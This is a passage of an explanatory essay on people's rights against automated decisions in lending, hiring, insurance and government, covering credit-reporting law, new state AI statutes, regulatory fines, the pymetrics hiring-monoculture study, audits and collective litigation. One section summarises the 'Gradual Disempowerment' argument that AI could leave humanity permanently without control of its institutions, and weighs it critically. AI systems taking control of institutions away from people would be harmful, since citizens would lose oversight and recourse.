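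The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps a rejected loan applicant correct a mistake in her credit report, such as a payment wrongly marked as missed. If the bank used a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau. If it used a credit score, it must also tell her the score and the main factors that lowered it. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute the mistake. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

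An American applicant may therefore find the stranger's payment faster than CK could find out why she was a bad risk. But federal law doesn't entitle her to learn what would have brought her over the cut-off, and Cheon and colleagues found, using public credit data, that the reasons on such notices often don't tell people what to change. The bank also doesn't have to have a person reconsider the loan. Once the bureau corrects its file, she can apply again and hope for a better score.

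The table compares what she could demand if a bank's software refused her without real human involvement.

| What she needs | EU | UK | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn that software decided | Yes | Yes | No |
| To see and correct her data | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a credit bureau's file |
| To learn what counted against her | Yes | Probably, but less certain than in the EU | Yes, the main reasons |
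| To learn what would have changed the result | Perhaps, as one form of explanation | No clear right | No |
| To have a person reconsider | Yes | Yes | No |

### State laws, insurers and federal agencies

Some American states are trying to fill these gaps. California's privacy agency has written rules on software that replaces or largely replaces human decisions about jobs, housing, health care and loans. From 1 January 2027, businesses that already use such software must tell people before using it on them, explain its logic and the result on request, and let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can change the decision. The rules will probably do little for the woman, though, because California's privacy law exempts most of the data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law and the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

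Colorado's law would help her more, if it takes effect. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, but it replaced that law before anyone had to comply. The new version, signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists lending among those decisions. So a bank could not avoid the law just by having a loan officer sign the refusal.

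Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* lists what people will get under the law, including notice before the software is used, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data and meaningful human review. Federal credit law does not provide for such a review.

Colorado gave up other protections in exchange. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the requirement to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), which attributes the retreat to worries about overregulation. This leaves individuals to find more of the problems themselves. A woman can find a stranger's payment in her own file, but she can't tell from it that the software gives lower scores to a whole neighbourhood.

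Since January 2026, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers and some other health insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation for medical treatment. If the roofer with the damaged spine had such a plan, "not medically necessary" should no longer be enough, but the insurer still wouldn't have to tell him that giving up smoking would change the decision.

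Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software must also consider the patient's own medical history and not rely only on data about groups. Arizona, Maryland and Texas have passed similar limits. These laws require a qualified person to sign the refusal, but the Cigna doctors who barely looked at the claims they refused were also qualified.

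An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including tests before use and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply unless they obtain a waiver. The Biden administration had also told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but the new memo omits this. The memo creates no rights that people can enforce in court. It would cover a federal agency that lends to farmers but not the woman's private bank.

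### Requests, answers and fines

Evidence on how people use these rights is patchy. In 2024, European data protection authorities asked 1,185 organisations how they handle requests for personal data. About two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high. That is better than CK's experience suggests, but organisations were mostly describing their own procedures, and few of the requests would have concerned automated decisions. Britain's regulator received more than 15,000 complaints about data requests in the year to March 2023. Figures are hard to find on how often people ask a bank for human review under Article 22, and how often the review changes the decision.

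Regulators have sometimes fined lenders for poor explanations. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its software had refused a credit card to a customer with a high regular income and a good credit record. When he asked, the bank described its scoring in general terms and wouldn't tell him what had counted against him. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated rejections of credit card applications to the applicants, some of whom also had good credit.

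The customers in these cases had reason to suspect a mistake because they knew their finances were sound. Someone with a weaker financial record may accept a wrong refusal without questioning it.

Companies can also make it hard for people to use their right to see their data. In January 2024, the Dutch data protection regulator announced a €10 million fine against Uber, partly because drivers had difficulty requesting their data through its app. More than 170 French drivers had complained, with help from a human-rights group.

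In the United States, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to check its AI model for unfair results and had sent some rejected applicants letters that gave inaccurate reasons. An applicant would have had trouble proving on her own that the reasons were inaccurate, because she would have needed to compare her letter with the model.

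Americans make heavy use of the right to dispute a credit file. The federal consumer finance regulator received more than two million complaints about credit reporting in 2024, although companies say that credit-repair firms generate many of them. The best test of whether disputes work is a study that the Federal Trade Commission published in 2013, in which researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit reports. About a quarter found an error that might affect their score, and four out of five who filed a dispute got a report changed. However, participants had a trained helper on the phone, which none of the laws in the US or Europe provides.

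## What changes when most institutions decide this way?

People who can't get a refusal corrected can usually apply somewhere else, which may protect them better than an appeal, but only if the next bank or employer judges them differently. When many institutions buy the same software, or software trained in similar ways, one mistake or strange rule can affect every application a person makes.

Derek Mobley, an American jobseeker, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley, who is Black and over 40, sued Workday for discrimination, which the company denies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. His rejections don't prove that the software was at fault, since each employer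 may have had its own reason.

### Rejected by everyone

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary hiring rule is not in itself legally or morally wrong. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) summarises the danger they see as an "algorithmic leviathan", which imposes one outcome across a whole sector. Slow typists whom one employer's software marks down for no good reason can work for another employer, unless every employer uses that software.

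Suppose each employer's software rejects half of all applicants, and someone applies to ten employers. The chance that all ten reject this person depends on how often the programs reject the same people.

| How the ten employers decide | Chance that all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1% |
| With one shared judgment for 8% of applicants, and independently for the rest | 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 4.1% |
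| With one shared judgment for everyone | 50% |

Each employer is equally strict in all three cases, so someone looking at only one employer wouldn't notice the difference. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) therefore proposes dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. In the middle row of the table, that ratio is about 42.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap among real applicants. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and scored traits such as risk-taking and planning. Pymetrics trained each model on the results of at least 50 people already doing the job, and used 42 of its models at more than one company. It kept each applicant's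 results for 330 days and reused them for other jobs, so one bad session could affect almost a year of applications.

The software recommended rejecting about 42% of applications on average. Of the people who applied for four positions, it recommended rejecting 10% from all four. Of those who applied for ten, it recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. Both figures would have been lower if each decision had been independent of the others.

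The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied for, applicants needed to apply for 25 jobs to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

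Some of this overlap may be reasonable, because a person who plans badly could be a poor choice for many jobs. To show that shared software was responsible, Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, rejections by different firms looked independent. But the fictional applicants were designed to be about equally attractive, so there were no weak candidates for every firm to turn down. The comparison therefore can't show how often ten human recruiters would all reject the same real person.

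Employers that choose different vendors may still make similar mistakes if the vendors' products rely on language models. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, a jobseeker may therefore gain less from applying to another employer.

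### Whether shared software costs anyone a job

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared software excludes more people, because employers with vacancies still have to hire someone. If two firms use the same ranking and the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up.

They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the same candidate gets no job in 12. The chance is one in three either way. With a fixed number of jobs, shared software may change who is unemployed but not how many people are.

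This reply is strong for hiring but weaker for loans and insurance. A bank doesn't have a fixed number of car loans to give out, so it can refuse everyone below its cut-off. If all banks use the same score, the same people will go without. A woman whose file contains a stranger's missed payment would do better if at least one lender used other data.

Even in hiring, it matters whether the same people are rejected year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will take new qualifications and recent work into account. That helps only applicants who can find out which qualifications count. When employers use the same software, secrecy does more harm, because an applicant who doesn't know the rule fails everywhere. A good explanation also becomes more valuable, because it would help with every application.

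They take another objection more seriously. When employers use different tools, a good candidate whom one tool underrates can still get hired elsewhere, so employers as a group may choose better people. They think a vendor could get much the same benefit by combining many algorithms into one, but are unsure whether this is practical.

Creel proposes that employers add some randomness, so that an applicant just below the cutoff sometimes reaches a human reviewer. This would make employers less likely to all reject the same applicants, but it may be unpopular. *Systemizing Multiplicity* cites 2024 research in which users strongly disliked deliberate randomness in automated decisions.

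### Governments that need their citizens less

Citizens can't easily switch to another government, but they can vote, and governments also depend on them in other ways. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence is much of what keeps governments responsive. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and an angry enough population can make a country ungovernable.

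If AI does more of this work, a government has less to lose by ignoring people. AI systems that draft and interpret laws could also make the rules too complex for citizens to understand or criticise without help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which services improve and elections continue, but voters and even politicians have little influence over what the state does. In the worst case, the state treats people as a nuisance, and humanity permanently loses control of its institutions.

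The evidence for the mechanism in this argument is better than the evidence for its forecast. Governments are giving administrative work to AI, as the rapid growth of the US federal inventory of AI uses shows. The evidence that this makes government harder to criticise is mixed. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal left people unable to understand or contest what the state was doing to them, but people wrote the harmful rules in both cases, and inquiries could eventually explain them.

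There are few examples of laws written by AI. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters that one member had asked ChatGPT to write. He told his colleagues only after it had become law. The ordinance was short and easy to read, so the problem was that the councillors didn't know ChatGPT had written it when they voted. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a much more ambitious plan for AI-assisted lawmaking.

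The claim that governments neglect people they don't need is based largely on evidence from countries that depend on oil income. Michael Ross found in 2001 that states with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over a much longer period, reported in 2011 that growing oil and mineral income did not generally make a country less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI profits work like oil money, their effect on a country may depend heavily on how strong its institutions were beforehand.

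So far, little evidence suggests that rich democracies can do without their citizens' money. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in more than four fifths of US federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. Forecasting a permanent loss of control means assuming that governments will stop needing this money, that they will respond by neglecting people, and that voters won't be able to stop them in time. Each assumption is possible, but no existing country has gone through all three steps.

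### Whether AI wears institutions down

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) expect damage much sooner. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. In their view, AI destroys these institutions by weakening expertise, cutting short the arguments through which institutions make decisions, and isolating people from one another.

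In one of their examples, a taxpayer receives a bill for $100,000. The tax office can't say how its AI arrived at the figure but assumes that it is free of bias and arithmetical errors. The taxpayer has lost the chance to dispute the bill, and the office's staff no longer know the rule well enough to notice if it is wrong or to suggest a better one. Hartzog and Silbey add that people accept rules partly because they can discuss and challenge them. An employee may risk a career to object to a rule they think is unjust, whereas software would apply it without objection.

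Their evidence is stronger for AI's effects on individual workers than for its effects on institutions. They cite a survey in which office workers reported thinking less critically when they used AI, and another in which 42% of people who received poor AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. Neither survey shows that a court or university has stopped functioning. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, points out that public trust in institutions has been falling for years, so AI can't have started the decline. The AI researcher Gary Marcus admires the paper but notes in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that its criticisms apply to current approaches, not every possible kind of AI.

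Institutions can also adapt, and a footnote in Hartzog and Silbey's own paper gives an example. Companies selling legal databases offered law schools cheap access if the schools trained students on their products. Several universities responded by building free public databases of the law.

AI could also make institutions easier to deal with. A chatbot can explain a benefit rule in plain words to someone who can't afford a lawyer, and help them appeal. AI can also show an agency where two of its rules conflict. If governments used it to shorten and clarify their rules, citizens might understand them better than they do now. That depends on officials wanting to be clear, and some may not. The Dutch tax authority, for example, would not tell parents which document was missing.

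The best reply is Hedden and Raghavan's argument that discrimination may be easier to find when decisions come from a single algorithm than when they emerge from many. The pymetrics study supports this. The researchers ran 939 people through 495 models, which produced almost 465,000 assessments, and no researcher could persuade 495 recruiters to do the same. But software is easier to examine than an official only for people who are allowed to examine it. The researchers needed the company's permission, signed non-disclosure agreements and had access only until the end of 2025.

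### Why individual rights may not be enough

Most laws that protect people from opaque decisions give individuals rights that they must use themselves. In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove and Hartzog think this approach is bound to fail because people deal with far too many organisations to manage their data with each one. When people don't use their rights, companies and commentators conclude that they don't care.

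AI adds a further difficulty because its decisions about one person depend on patterns in other people's data. The woman who was refused a car loan could inspect and correct every line of her file, but the weight the bank gives to a missed payment would still come from thousands of strangers' loans. Solove and Hartzog would rather limit what organisations may do with data, for example by banning some uses and giving companies a legal duty of loyalty like a trustee's.

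They are right that correcting a person's file can't change the formula applied to it. But they are too dismissive of individual rights. Many people who dispute their credit files get them changed, and Uber drivers used data rights to find out how the company had judged them. They also describe people as eagerly giving up control, which fits someone buying a smartphone better than a parent who needs childcare benefits.

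In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk criticises the explanations that these rights provide. Suppose a child-protection agency uses software to assess families and tells a mother that she could keep her child if she moved house and started mental health treatment. Knowing this gives her more power to keep her child, but it also gives the agency power over where she lives and how she treats her illness. She has to obey without knowing why those changes matter or whether others would have worked.

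Publishing how the model works would not solve this. Most citizens, and many officials, would need experts to interpret the information, and those experts often work for the companies that build the systems. Pamuk therefore wants officials to justify the whole system in public. They would have to say what it is for, which mistakes they consider worse, and who gains or loses from it. Voters could debate those answers without understanding the mathematics.

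This would be useful to the public but would not replace an individual explanation. The mother would learn why the agency would rather investigate too many families than too few, but not what had counted against her. Human caseworkers also make intrusive demands, but as Pamuk points out, parents can at least argue with them.

### What people have achieved together

Public pressure worked quickly in Britain in 2020. After the pandemic cancelled the A-level exams that decide university places, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to assign grades based on each school's past results and on how teachers ranked their students. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Students protested, and within days the government dropped the algorithm's grades. The head of the regulator and the education department's most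 senior civil servant both left their jobs.

Pamuk credits the government's explanation of its design choices, which let the public trace the unfair results to particular decisions. The students also had advantages that most people lack, because they all got their grades on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. The solution had a drawback too, because using teachers' grades instead raised the share of top grades from about a quarter to nearly two fifths.

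Openness alone achieved less in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software helps officials decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county published its methods and paid for outside reviews, but researchers still disagree about whether the software is biased. Pamuk notes that the debate has been mostly among academics, with little involvement from the families the software affects.

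Audits can find problems that no individual could see, but the result depends on what the auditor compares. Across all its clients, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, which passes the usual American test for possible discrimination (at least 80%). When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11% of positions failed that test for Black applicants, and those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The researchers recommend that auditors always check each position.

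An audit also has to take place and have consequences. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Auditing worked better in Amsterdam, which had software meant to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the software on real applications in 2023, found that it still treated some groups unfairly, and abandoned it.

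Courts can stop a system entirely. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from many agencies and flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Civil-rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind it, largely because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. The groups didn't need to find anyone who could prove that a score had harmed them. Since February 2025 the EU has also banned some uses of AI, including most software that infers workers' emotions, but evidence of what those bans have changed is still hard to find.

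Unions can pay for lawyers and experts and compare many members' cases. Houston's teachers and Uber's drivers both won with a union's help. A 2024 EU directive gives representatives of people who work through apps the right to information about automated systems and to an expert's help, which large platforms must pay for. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to judge its effects.

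Rejected jobseekers seldom have a union, and they don't know whom else the same software turned down. In July 2025 the judge in Mobley's case ordered Workday to list the employers that had used certain AI features, as a step towards telling other applicants that they could join the case. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in rejecting 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Most of those applicants could not have found out on their own that they might have a claim.
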